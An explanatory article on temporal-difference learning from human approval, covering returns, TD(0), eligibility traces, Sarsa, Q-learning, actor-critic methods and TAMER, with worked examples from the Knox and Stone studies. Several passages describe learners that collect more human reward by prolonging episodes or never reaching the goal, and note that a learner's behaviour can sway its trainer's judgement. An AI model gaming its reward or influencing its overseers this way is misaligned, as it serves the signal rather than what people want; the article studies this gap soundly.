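# Temporal-difference learning from human approval and the estimation of cumulative reward

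## Reward, return and what changes when a person gives the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program (the learner, or agent) acts, receives a number called the reward that represents how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In most applications a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, such as plus one for winning a game of chess and minus one for losing. But a person who watches the learner and reacts to what it does can also supply the reward. Temporal-difference learning, one of the main families of methods in the field, estimates how much reward lies ahead by using each prediction to correct the one before it. It was developed around programmed rewards, which behave differently from rewards given by people.

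Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied a simple case in which a person gives the reward. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to teach a simulated robot called Kermitbot to find water in a maze as fast as possible. The maze had 30 cells, and the shortest route to the water took 19 moves. Roughly every 0.8 seconds the robot moved up, down, left or right, and the trainer could not steer it. Pressing the forward slash key gave reward and flashed the screen blue, while pressing z gave punishment and flashed it red. The software counted each press as +1 or −1, but the trainers never learned those values. Trainers were told only that rapid pressing made the signal stronger and that a slight delay did no harm. They could decide how to use the keys, so one trainer might praise every step in the right direction, while another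 might wait and praise heavily once the robot reached the water.

An approval signal is any reaction from a person, such as praise or scolding, that a learner treats as evidence of how good its behaviour was. Human reward is an approval signal converted into a number for training.

### States, actions and return

The standard description of a problem like Kermitbot's is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the 30 cells), a set of actions (the four moves), the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R(s, a) that gives the reward for action a in state s, a starting state, and a discount factor, explained below. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. Where Kermitbot ends up after moving left depends on its cell and the walls around it, not on how it got there. The learner's policy,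 written π, is its rule for choosing actions, and it usually gives a probability for each action in each state.

A learner that cared only about the next reward would be easy to build and often useless, since good outcomes tend to need several steps. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the cumulative reward from a moment onward:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + ...

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay.

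Suppose Kermitbot is four moves from the water and each key press counts towards the move it follows. The trainer praises the first move with one press, scolds the second with one press, doesn't respond to the third, and praises the fourth, which takes Kermitbot into the water, with five quick presses. The rewards are +1, −1, 0 and +5.

- At γ = 0, G = 1.
- At γ = 0.9, G = 1 − 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 × 5 = 3.745.
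- At γ = 1, G = 1 − 1 + 0 + 5 = 5.

Suppose a different opening move would have earned two presses of praise and nothing afterwards. Its return is 2 at every discount factor. This move is the better choice with γ = 0, but the road to the water is better with γ = 0.9 or 1. The better choice changes only because the designer chose a different γ, since the trainer pressed the same keys in each case. A learner with γ = 0 is called myopic because it maximises only immediate reward.

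Because γ applies per step, how much a delayed reward counts also depends on how long each step lasts. Knox and Stone mention a system for training a prosthesis controller that used γ = 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds. Even with γ that close to 1, a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its full value.

### Value, advantage and the end of the task

The learner cannot see its return in advance, so it uses value functions to estimate it. V(s) is the estimated return from state s if the learner follows its policy from there. Q(s, a) is the estimated return if it takes action a in state s first and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

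In the example above, with γ = 0.9, the move towards the water has Q = 3.745 and the dead end has Q = 2. If the policy picks each of them half the time, V is their average, about 2.87, and the advantages are about +0.87 and −0.87. The dead end has a negative advantage because a better move was available. Q alone would make it seem a decent choice, since both moves have positive values.

Temporal-difference methods learn value estimates from experience using the TD error, the difference between the value predicted for a state and the sum of the reward received and the discounted value of the next state. Kermitbot's software instead used value iteration. It fitted a reward model, which predicted the human reward for each action in each cell. Since it also had the map of the maze, it could sweep through all 30 cells about 40 times per move and reset each cell's value to the highest available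 sum of predicted reward and discounted value of the next cell. Like temporal-difference learning, value iteration corrects one estimate using another, but it requires knowing in advance where every action leads.

Tasks can also be episodic or continuing. An episodic task ends in a final state, after which no reward accrues and the next attempt starts afresh, while a continuing task goes on indefinitely. The same maze can be either. In one version of the experiment, reaching the water ended the episode. In another, the robot moved from the water straight back to the start, and any reward the trainer gave next still counted towards the return of earlier moves.

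A reward of +1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the sum is infinite, so undiscounted return is safe only where episodes reliably end. A generous trainer might add a positive constant c to every reward. In a continuing task with γ below 1, this raises every value by c/(1 − γ) and does not change the ranking of policies. In an episodic task, the return from a longer episode includes the constant more times, so the added reward can make prolonging an episode worth more than finishing it.

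### What the theory takes for granted

In the standard theory, the reward function is fixed, so the same action in the same state always earns the same reward, at least on average. The reward for a step arrives with that step. The reward function counts as part of the environment, so the learner cannot change it, even if it knows how the function works. The reward also defines the goal, since the best policy is by definition the one with the highest expected return. For this reason, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) describe programmed reward as "flawless by definition" in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*.

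The broader claim behind this is the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Researchers dispute how far it reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) specifies what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or rejecting it outright. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it as one of the dogmas. The dispute is about whether any such signal could capture a goal. Human reward raises a further, more practical problem, because the person giving it may not be producing that signal.

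A person's reward function changes during training. In their survey of robots that learn from people, *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) report that teachers react less often as learning goes on, because they get bored or tired, and that cumulative reward falls as a result. A robot's return can therefore fall while the robot gets better at its task. Trainers also adjust their feedback to how the learner responds. One of Kermitbot's trainers wrote afterwards that the robot had reacted little to the reward key and that only punishment had worked. Feedback that varies with how well the learner has been behaving is called policy-dependent, and a function of the current state and action alone cannot represent it.

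Human reward arrives late because people need time to see, judge and press a key. Kermitbot's software assumed that each press referred to something between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier, and divided the credit accordingly. Programmed reward arrives on time but often carries little information. In mountain car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain the momentum to climb one, the usual reward is −1 at every step until the car reaches the top, so no single −1 distinguishes a good push from a bad one. Knox and colleagues point out that a person watching has some idea of where a push leads, and so can judge its long-run merit with one key press. They therefore describe human reward as rich and only trivially delayed, and programmed reward as sparse and delayed.

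Human reward can still be sparse in another way, because people don't react to many actions. Silence might mean that the trainer is indifferent, is satisfied or has looked away, so it isn't obvious whether to count it as zero reward or ignore it. Kermitbot's software treated a step without a press as evidence of zero reward. For the mountain-car data in the same work, Knox and Stone updated the reward model only when the trainer reacted.

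People also make mistakes, accept poor performance and lose interest, and they tend to praise more than they scold. Knox and colleagues describe how this affects learners built on TAMER, a myopic framework that fits a model of human reward, picks the action with the highest predicted reward and makes no temporal-difference updates. In Tetris and mountain car, these learners performed far better early in training than conventional learners using programmed reward, but many of the conventional learners later overtook them. This is roughly what one would expect if human reward is informative but sometimes wrong.

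The same work contains a more direct test of whether human reward can replace programmed reward. The learner was Sarsa(λ), which does use temporal-difference updates, in the mountain-car task with its usual reward. Two trainers each gave feedback for ten episodes out of 500. One version of the learner added the predicted human reward to the programmed reward and learned its value estimates from the sum. The other used the predicted human reward only to influence its choice of actions, and it beat unaided Sarsa(λ) regardless of when the training took place. Adding the rewards together helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the end of training and took about 100 episodes to recover. Knox and colleagues connect the collapse with the temporal-difference updates, which continued to build value estimates from predicted human reward after training ended. Both trainers co-wrote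 the paper and knew the task well, so the result may not carry over to ordinary users. Poor training is an unlikely explanation for the collapse, though, because the same two people trained the version that succeeded.

The remaining assumption is that reward is beyond the learner's control. This holds in chess, where a program cannot change the rules that decide whether it has won, but it may not hold when a person gives the reward, because the learner's behaviour can change that person's judgement.

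### The learning objective and the task objective

When a programmed reward defines the goal, the learner's success is measured by how much reward it collects. With a human trainer, collecting reward and achieving the goal are separate matters, so Knox and Stone distinguish two objectives. The learning objective is what the algorithm maximises, for instance the expected sum of future human reward. The task objective is what the person wants, which exists only in the person's head, so the algorithm has no access to it. In their example, a trainer who wants a robot to come to her rewards every movement in her direction and no others. Although her signals are sensible, a robot that maximises their sum may, in some settings, perform badly at coming to her.

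They found this gap in data from real trainers. They fitted a reward model to the recorded reactions of each of 19 people who had taught the mountain-car task, then trained a Sarsa(λ) learner on each model at many discount factors. For 16 of the 19 models, the learner collected more predicted human reward at every discount factor where the car never reached the top than at any where it did.

Programmers also write reward functions that produce the same gap, but they can inspect and rewrite them. A designer who works with human reward controls only the learning objective, by setting the discount factor and deciding whether the learner experiences the task as episodic or continuing. Knox and Stone argue that designers should fit these choices to the reward that people naturally give, rather than count on people to adapt to them. Their trainers did adapt to some extent, so the advice is about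 how much adaptation designers can ask of people.

### Kinds of approval signal

Key presses are only one way of telling a learner how it is doing. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts human feedback along nine dimensions, among them whether the person gives it deliberately, whether the system asked for it, and whether it judges a behaviour on its own or against another. The kinds in common use include:

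- presses of a key or button while the behaviour is going on, and sliders or dials that do the same job with a graded value;
- ratings, for which *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives two usual scales, a binary −1 or 1 and a score from 1 to 10;
- comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two stretches of behaviour or ranks several, a format that researchers favour on the assumption that people find it easier than scoring;
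- corrections, which refer to something the learner has just done and usually come together with other feedback;
- speech, gestures, displays of emotion and touch, all of which Akalin and Loutfi found in use as sources of reward for robots, along with looser measures such as engagement and attention;
- the traces that people leave in the ordinary use of a product, such as an emoji under a reply or a suggested edit that they accept, often with no thought of training anything.

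Some forms of human feedback, such as key presses, are already close to numbers. A comparison is not, and unlike a key press, it has no zero. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change which of two equally long stretches of behaviour a person prefers, so comparisons of this kind cannot reveal the constant. In an episodic task, that constant can determine whether finishing gives the agent a higher return than continuing.

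## How temporal-difference learning estimates cumulative reward

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first formal results on temporal-difference (TD) learning. Programs such as Arthur Samuel's checkers player and Sutton's own Adaptive Heuristic Critic had already used the idea, but nobody understood well why it worked. TD methods learn from the difference between successive predictions, whereas conventional methods learn from the difference between a prediction and the eventual outcome.

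### From the return to the update

Every return consists of the next reward plus a discounted remainder:

G = r₁ + γ·(r₂ + γ·r₃ + ...)

The part in brackets is the return from the next state. Averaging both sides over everything that can happen under the policy π gives a recursion, known as the Bellman equation, which the true values must satisfy:

V(s) = E[r + γ·V(s′)]

E is the expected value, r is the reward for the step, and s′ is the state that follows s. A final state has a value of 0.

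A learner that knew the probability of every reward and every next state could calculate the right-hand side directly, much as Kermitbot's software did with its map of the maze. A TD learner has no such map. It takes one step, observes one reward and one next state, and treats them as a sample of what usually happens. It doesn't know the true value of s′ either, so it uses its current estimate. This gives the target r + γ·V(s′), and the TD error is the gap between the target and the present estimate:

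δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

The learner then corrects part of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·δ

The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error is used to correct the estimate. This is the simplest TD method, called TD(0). Correcting one estimate using another is called bootstrapping, which Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in *Reinforcement Learning* as learning "a guess from a guess".

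The TD error measures surprise, so it can differ from the reward in sign as well as size. If a trainer praises a step exactly as much as the learner predicted, δ is zero and the learner's estimate doesn't change. If the expected praise doesn't come, δ is negative even though the trainer never scolded. Neuroscientists have found a similar pattern in the firing of dopamine neurons.

### A chain of three states

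Suppose a learner passes through three states, A, B and C, and then the episode ends. A trainer praises it once, with a reward of 1, as it leaves C. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and let all values start at 0. The learner goes through the chain three times and updates each state's value as it leaves that state.

| | Leaving A | Leaving B | Leaving C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0; V(A) = 0 | δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0; V(B) = 0 | δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1; V(C) = 0.5 |
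| Pass 2 | δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0; V(A) = 0 | δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45; V(B) = 0.225 | δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5; V(C) = 0.75 |
| Pass 3 | δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.225 − 0 = 0.2025; V(A) ≈ 0.101 | δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45; V(B) = 0.45 | δ = 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25; V(C) = 0.875 |

The true values are 1 for C, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for A. After three passes, the estimates are 87.5% of the true value for C, 50% for B and 12.5% for A.

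The trainer never reacted to anything that happened in A or B. Their values rose because C's value rose first, and the increase spread back one state per pass. A single reaction at the end of a task can therefore eventually guide the choices at the beginning, but the process is slow. If a TD(0) learner repeatedly followed Kermitbot's 19-move route to the water, and the trainer praised only the last move, the estimate for the starting cell would stay at 0 until the 19th pass.

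### Value functions with parameters

A table with one entry per state is fine for a small maze but not for a robot with a camera, which may never see exactly the same image twice. Designers then use a function V(s; w) whose output depends on a list of adjustable numbers w, called weights. It may be a weighted sum of features of the state or a neural network. The update becomes:

w ← w + α·δ·∇V(s; w)

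The gradient ∇V(s; w) measures how much the estimate for s would change with each weight, so the update makes the largest changes to the weights that affect the estimate most. When the values are stored in a table, each state has its own weight, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

This looks like ordinary gradient descent on the squared error ½·(r + γ·V(s′; w) − V(s; w))², but it leaves something out. The target also depends on w, through V(s′; w), and the update treats it as a constant. Sutton and Barto therefore call methods of this kind semi-gradient methods. The full gradient would give a different rule:

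w ← w + α·δ·(∇V(s; w) − γ·∇V(s′; w))

The chain shows why designers usually avoid the full gradient. When the learner leaves B on the second pass, δ is 0.45. The usual update raises V(B) by 0.225 and leaves V(C) unchanged. The full gradient would also lower V(C) by 0.9 × 0.225, from 0.5 to about 0.30, although C's true value is 1. It reduces the disagreement between the two estimates by changing both, which moves the more accurate one towards the less accurate one. The target is meant to approximate the observed return, which doesn't depend on the weights.

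In this chain the full gradient would still reach the right values, because those values make every TD error zero. With random transitions it generally wouldn't, because even perfect estimates leave some TD error at each step, and the full gradient can reduce that error further by moving the estimated values of the possible next states closer together than their true values. Holding the target fixed avoids this, but the update then doesn't follow the gradient of the squared TD error, so the usual guarantees for gradient descent don't apply.

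### Bootstrapping against waiting for the return

The obvious alternative is to wait. A learner that uses Monte Carlo estimates records all the rewards until the episode ends, calculates the actual return G from each state and updates towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·(G − V(s))

This is not a TD method, because its target contains no estimate. It does much better on the chain because the praise changes every state's value at the end of the first pass. With the same α, three passes give V(A) ≈ 0.709, V(B) ≈ 0.788 and V(C) = 0.875.

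Randomness makes Monte Carlo estimates unreliable, but the chain contains none. A return includes the noise of every reward up to the end of the episode. Suppose each reward carries independent random noise with variance σ², for instance because a trainer's presses vary from one occasion to the next. In a very long episode, the noise in the return has a variance of σ²/(1 − γ²), which is about 5.3σ² at γ = 0.9 and about 50σ² at γ = 0.99. Random actions and transitions add more variance. The TD target includes the noise of only one reward, plus any variation in the estimated value of the next state.

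The drawback of TD learning is that its target is biased. The Monte Carlo target is right on average for the policy that produced the episode, but the TD target is wrong whenever V(s′) is wrong. On the second pass through the chain, the TD target for A was still 0, although every observed return from A was 0.81. This bias shrinks as the estimates for later states improve, but much of the early learning goes into removing it.

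No one has proved whether temporal-difference or Monte Carlo methods learn faster in general. Sutton and Barto compared TD(0) with a Monte Carlo method on a random walk along five states in a row. Each walk started in the middle state and moved left or right with equal probability, and the only reward was 1 for leaving at the right-hand end. Averaged over 100 runs, TD(0) had consistently lower error. Its error was also lower when both methods went over all past episodes repeatedly until their estimates settled. This is surprising because the Monte Carlo estimates then fit the observed returns as closely as possible.

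Their explanation uses eight short episodes. One starts in state A, moves to B with no reward and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B and end at once, six with a reward of 1 and one with 0. B led to a reward in six of eight episodes, so Monte Carlo and TD(0) both give it a value of 0.75. Monte Carlo gives A a value of 0, because the only return from A was 0. TD(0) gives A the same value as B, because A led to B with no reward on the way. The Monte Carlo estimate fits the data perfectly, but the TD(0) estimate should predict future episodes better if what happens after B does not depend on how the learner got there.

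This condition is the Markov property, and a human trainer may break it. If the trainer withholds praise in B because she disliked what the learner did in A, the zero is evidence about A and the Monte Carlo answer is more accurate. The designer could repair the TD estimate by including the earlier behaviour in the state description, but would need to know which behaviour influenced the trainer.

Bootstrapping also lets learning start before the outcome is known. Sutton and Barto describe a driver who expects to be home in 30 minutes and, after 25, is still in a traffic jam with an estimated 25 minutes to go. The driver already has reason to raise the first prediction towards 50 minutes. A Monte Carlo method can't make that correction until the journey is over, and in a continuing task it might never make it.

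### n-step returns, λ-returns and eligibility traces

A learner can also wait for a few rewards and bootstrap after that. The n-step return uses n observed rewards and then the estimated value of the state reached:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₁ + γ·r₂ + ... + γⁿ⁻¹·rₙ + γⁿ·V(sₙ)

This is the TD(0) target when n = 1 and the full return when n is as long as the episode. A two-step method would have raised V(B) to 0.45 on the first pass through the chain, because the two-step return from B includes the praise. Sutton and Barto tried values of n from 1 to 512 on a random walk with 19 states, and intermediate values gave the lowest error over the first ten episodes. The best n depends on the task and on α, so the experiment supports using an intermediate n but not any particular value.

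The λ-return avoids choosing a single n by averaging over all of them. A number λ (lambda) from 0 to 1 sets the weights:

G^λ = (1 − λ)·(G⁽¹⁾ + λ·G⁽²⁾ + λ²·G⁽³⁾ + ...)

When an episode ends, all the remaining weight goes to the full return. The λ-return equals the one-step return at λ = 0 and the full return at λ = 1. On the first pass from A with λ = 0.8, the one-step return has weight 0.2 and the two-step return has weight 0.16. Both returns are 0 because all the estimates are still 0. The full return of 0.81 has the remaining weight of 0.64, so the λ-return is 0.64 × 0.81 = 0.5184.

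Calculated this way, the λ-return requires waiting for the later rewards. An eligibility trace gives almost the same result without the wait. The learner keeps a number e(s) for each state. At every step it multiplies all these numbers by γλ and adds 1 to the number for the present state. Then it applies the current TD error to every state in proportion to its trace:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·δ·e(s), for all s

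When the learner leaves C on the first pass, the traces are 1 for C, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for B and 0.72² = 0.5184 for A. The TD error is 1, so with α = 0.5 the new values are V(C) = 0.5, V(B) = 0.36 and V(A) ≈ 0.259. V(A) increases by half of 0.5184, the same correction that the λ-return gives.

The two calculations agree because an error measured over many steps is a weighted sum of one-step TD errors. If the estimates don't change during the episode, the Monte Carlo error for a state equals the TD error there, plus γ times the next TD error, plus γ² times the one after, and so on. The trace adds these terms to the state's update one at a time, with an extra factor of λ for each step. This method, TD(λ), uses TD updates even at λ = 1, where its target matches the Monte Carlo target.

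The agreement is only approximate if the estimates change at every step, as they do in practice. A later version, true online TD(λ), makes it exact for linear value functions and takes at most twice the computation time of TD(λ). *An Empirical Evaluation of True Online TD(λ)* (2015) reports that it learned at least as fast as TD(λ) in every domain tested. It also removes the need to choose a type of trace, such as one that adds up when a state recurs or one that resets to 1.

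Eligibility traces suit approval signals that arrive a little late, because they can still credit the behaviour that caused the reaction. The method is crude, though, because the most recent state gets the largest share of the credit even if the trainer was reacting to something that happened three steps earlier.

### Sarsa and Q-learning

State values alone don't tell a learner what to do unless it knows where each action leads. If it estimates Q(s, a) instead, it can simply compare the actions available in its present state. Sarsa applies the TD update to pairs of states and actions:

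Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa is named after the five items in its update: state, action, reward, next state and next action. G. A. Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan introduced the algorithm in 1994. The next action, a′, is the one the learner actually takes, so Sarsa estimates the value of the learner's current policy, including any random moves it makes to explore. Methods that evaluate the policy they are following are called on-policy. Adding eligibility traces to Sarsa gives Sarsa(λ), which Knox and colleagues used in the mountain-car experiments.

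Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces the next action's value with the highest value available:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning computes its target as if the learner will take the action with the highest estimated value from then on, whatever it actually does. It is therefore off-policy, meaning it learns about one policy while following another.

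Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning and Sarsa on a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each move had a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff had a reward of −100 and sent the learner back to the start. Both learners made a random move 10% of the time. Q-learning found the shortest path, along the cliff's edge, and occasionally fell off because of its random moves. Sarsa took those moves into account and settled on a longer path away from the edge, so it collected more reward during training. A human trainer reacts to the behaviour they see during training, so a method's performance while it explores may affect the feedback as well as the score.

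Taking the maximum also biases estimates upward. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the learner has a noisy estimate of each, the highest estimate will probably be above 0. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, going right ended the episode with a reward of 0, while going left led to a choice of many actions with noisy rewards that averaged −0.1. Q-learning at first strongly favoured going left, because some of the actions there had happened to produce high rewards. Double Q-learning largely removes the problem by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to pick the best action and the other to estimate its value. Q-learning could overvalue an action in the same way if one generous person happened to rate it highly.

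### The actor-critic

Both algorithms derive the policy from the Q values. An actor-critic instead stores the policy as a function in its own right, with its own parameters θ (theta). This function is the actor. The critic estimates V with TD updates, and the same TD error trains the actor:

θ ← θ + β·δ·∇log π(a|s; θ)

β is the actor's step size, and the gradient points in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. After a positive TD error the action becomes more likely, and after a negative one it becomes less likely.

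The TD error is a sensible training signal because it estimates the advantage. If the critic's values are accurate, the average of r + γ·V(s′) after action a in state s is Q(s, a), and subtracting V(s) gives the advantage, A(s, a). A single TD error, δ, is a noisy sample of the advantage. Generalised advantage estimation, which is common in language model training, combines TD errors over several steps to reduce the critic's bias.

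In the earlier Kermitbot example, the dead-end move has a TD error of 2 + 0 − 2.87 = −0.87, which equals its advantage. Because the error is negative, the actor makes the move less likely even though the trainer praised it.

Subtracting a prediction matters most when all rewards are high. Sutton and Barto tested this on a simpler problem with ten actions and no change of state, where the learner subtracted its average reward so far instead of a critic's estimate. Raising all the rewards by 4 on average did not affect this learner. Without the subtraction, the higher rewards made learning considerably worse, because at first almost any action seemed worth repeating. A critic similarly protects against a trainer who praises nearly everything, but it doesn't remove the incentive to prolong an episode.

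### When the estimates converge

For a table of values and a fixed policy, TD(0) converges to the true values under a few conditions. The reward function and the environment must stay fixed, at least on average, and the learner must keep returning to every state. The step sizes must also shrink at a suitable rate:

Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞

The first condition keeps the steps large enough to overcome a bad starting estimate, and the second makes them small enough for the noise to die out. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both. Sutton proved in 1988 that the estimates converge on average, and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that they converge with probability 1.

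Bootstrapping from poor estimates still leads to good ones, largely because of the discount factor γ. If no estimate is wrong by more than 1 and γ = 0.9, the expected target is wrong by at most 0.9, because the reward part of it is correct and γ shrinks the error in the rest. Updates towards such targets therefore reduce the largest error on average. When γ = 1, this argument holds only if episodes reliably end.

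Q-learning with a table converges to the values of the best policy if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa does too, if its random exploration also fades over time.

The result extends to linear value functions, which are weighted sums of features, if the learner updates states as often as its policy visits them. The mean squared error of the estimates then settles at no more than 1/(1 − γ) times the minimum that the features allow. That is a factor of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is weak when distant rewards count heavily, although the actual error is often much smaller. There is no comparable guarantee for neural networks in general.

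The guarantee fails when a learner combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. Suppose a single weight w determines the values of two states, with V(X) = w and V(Y) = 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0. Let α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and let the training data contain only moves from X to Y. Each update has δ = 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w, so it multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.08. Starting from 1, w exceeds 2,000 after 100 updates. Each update raises the estimate for X, but it raises the target faster because the two states share a weight.

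An on-policy learner would also have to leave Y. If the episode ends there, the TD error is −2w, and since the gradient at Y is 2, the update multiplies w by 0.6. The two updates together multiply w by about 0.65 on each pass, so w goes to 0 as it should.

The combination doesn't always diverge, and the best-known program for learning Atari video games used all three elements successfully. But designers who use human reward are strongly tempted to train off-policy, because people's reactions are expensive to collect and they want to reuse those gathered under an older policy. Reweighting the old data can correct for how often each policy would have chosen the recorded actions, but not for changes in the trainer's standards since then.

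### When the reward drifts

All these results assume a fixed reward function, but people seldom provide one. The usual response is to keep α constant instead of letting it shrink. The estimates then never settle completely, but they can adjust when the rewards change. A reward received k updates ago has weight α·(1 − α)ᵏ, so each update multiplies the weight of all older evidence by (1 − α). At α = 0.1, that weight halves in about 6.6 updates (0.9^6.6 ≈ 0.5).

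Suppose a trainer has praised an action 100 times with a reward of 1, then changes her mind and gives it 0. In a task with no later rewards, an estimate of 1 falls below 0.5 after seven updates at α = 0.1. A plain average of all rewards, which corresponds to α = 1/n, takes 100 updates to fall to 0.5. The faster response makes the estimate noisier, because a constant α leaves it with a permanent variance of α/(2 − α) times that of the rewards, about 5% at α = 0.1 and a third at α = 0.5. No setting of α can both ignore a trainer's random lapses and respond at once to a real change of mind, since a single missing key press looks the same in both cases.

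Bootstrapping adds a further delay. Suppose the values in the A-B-C chain have reached 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the trainer stops praising. With α = 0.5 as before, after three passes V(C) has fallen to 0.125 and V(B) to 0.45, but V(A) is still about 0.709, 87.5% of its old value. The loss moves back through the chain as slowly as the original praise did, so the learner's estimate for A stays high for a while. Forgetting depends on the number of updates rather than the passage of time, so a state the learner hasn't visited for a month keeps its month-old value.

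A teacher's feedback can change even when their opinion has not. If teachers react less often because they are tired, software that counts silence as zero reward produces a series of negative TD errors, and the learner unlearns behaviour that the teacher still approves of. When feedback depends on the policy, the reward can also shift because the learner has improved, so each policy update may change the values that the critic estimates. A smaller step size makes those estimates less noisy but slower to track the changes. Convergence proofs that assume a fixed reward function no longer apply.

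## Turning human reactions into a numerical reward

Every update described so far uses a reward that belongs to a known step. When a person gives the reward, software has to construct it by working out which action a key press, a score or a smile refers to and what number to give the reaction.

### Reactions arrive late

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assumed that no trainer can react to a move in less than 0.2 seconds, based on studies of human response times. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, allowed for a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds for a robot's trainer using a handheld remote control. Both figures are the designers' assumptions, not measurements of the trainers.

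The delay hardly matters if the learner acts slowly. In the Tetris experiments of 2009, the program placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could react to each placement before the next. In mountain car, the program chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, so a press that comes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late is a response to an action one to six steps back. Software that credits the press to the current action may reinforce a push to the left when the trainer liked an earlier push to the right.

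The software therefore divides the credit among recent actions. Suppose a learner acts every 0.25 seconds and the trainer presses the praise key once, just as an action ends. The software assumes the trainer is reacting to a moment between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. Each action's credit is the probability that the press referred to it, which is the fraction of that range the action occupied.

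| Action | Seconds before the press | Overlap with the range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.25 | 0.05 s | 0.083 |
| One step back | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 s | 0.417 |
| Two steps back | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 s | 0.417 |
| Three steps back | 0.75 to 1 | 0.05 s | 0.083 |

An eligibility trace would give the latest action the largest share, although here it has only an 8% chance of being the one the trainer meant. For delays that are not equally likely, the credit is the integral of the delay's probability density f over the action's time:

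c = ∫ f(x) dx, from the end of the action to its start, in seconds before the press

The robot, called Nexi, also added a delay, because it took a moment to start moving visibly after a change of command. The trainer could still be reacting to the old movement when the software had already recorded the new action. Knox, Stone and Breazeal made turns last 2.5 seconds and other actions 1.5 seconds, which gave the trainer time to see and judge each one. Sessions failed most often because the cameras lost track of the object that Nexi was supposed to respond to. The trainer, unaware of this, kept judging the robot by the object's actual position, a problem that no delay distribution would have fixed.

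### TAMER

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It assumes that the trainer has a rule in mind, H(s, a), that assigns a human reward to each action in each state. The learner builds a model of that rule, Ĥ(s, a), and acts on the model's predictions. In the version for fast tasks, it repeats four steps:

1. Add up the presses since the last time step to get the human reward h. If h is 0, skip to step 4.
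2. Describe each recent action by a list of features f, and combine the lists in proportion to their credits: F = Σ c·f.
3. Compare h with the model's prediction for this blend, w·F, and correct the weights: w ← w + α·(h − w·F)·F.
4. Take the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) in the present state.

Suppose each of the four actions in the table has its own weight, all weights start at 0, and α = 0.5. The first prediction is therefore 0, and a single press of +1 gives an error of 1. The weights of the two middle actions rise to 0.208 and those of the outer two to 0.042. If the trainer praises the same sequence again, the prediction is about 0.18 and the error falls to 0.82.

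This is supervised learning: the trainer's reactions serve as labels, and the learner fits a model to them. It also has a simple relation to temporal-difference learning. For action values, with human reward h in place of r, the TD error is

δ = h + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

At γ = 0 the middle term disappears:

δ = h − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) now estimates only the next human reward, which is exactly what Ĥ(s, a) predicts. The TD error becomes the ordinary prediction error of a regression. The regression target contains no estimate, so TAMER does not bootstrap and avoids the instability that bootstrapping can cause. But TAMER also doesn't pass reward back to earlier states, so in the chain of states A, B and C, praise on leaving C would never raise the values of A and B.

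Knox and Stone argue that TAMER doesn't need to pass reward back to earlier actions because the trainer, like someone judging a push in mountain car, has already considered the consequences. This assumes that the trainer can foresee them. TAMER also requires more work from her, because she has to teach the right turn at every corner, whereas a learner that plans ahead could work out the turns from her approval of the destination. VI-TAMER, the method behind Kermitbot, does plan ahead.

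A learner that always takes the action with the highest predicted reward would normally get stuck on its first success. In TAMER, the trainer can correct this by criticizing an action until its predicted reward drops below that of another. This fails if the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists. The predictions don't have to match the size of the trainer's rewards, since the learner behaves the same way as long as they rank the actions correctly.

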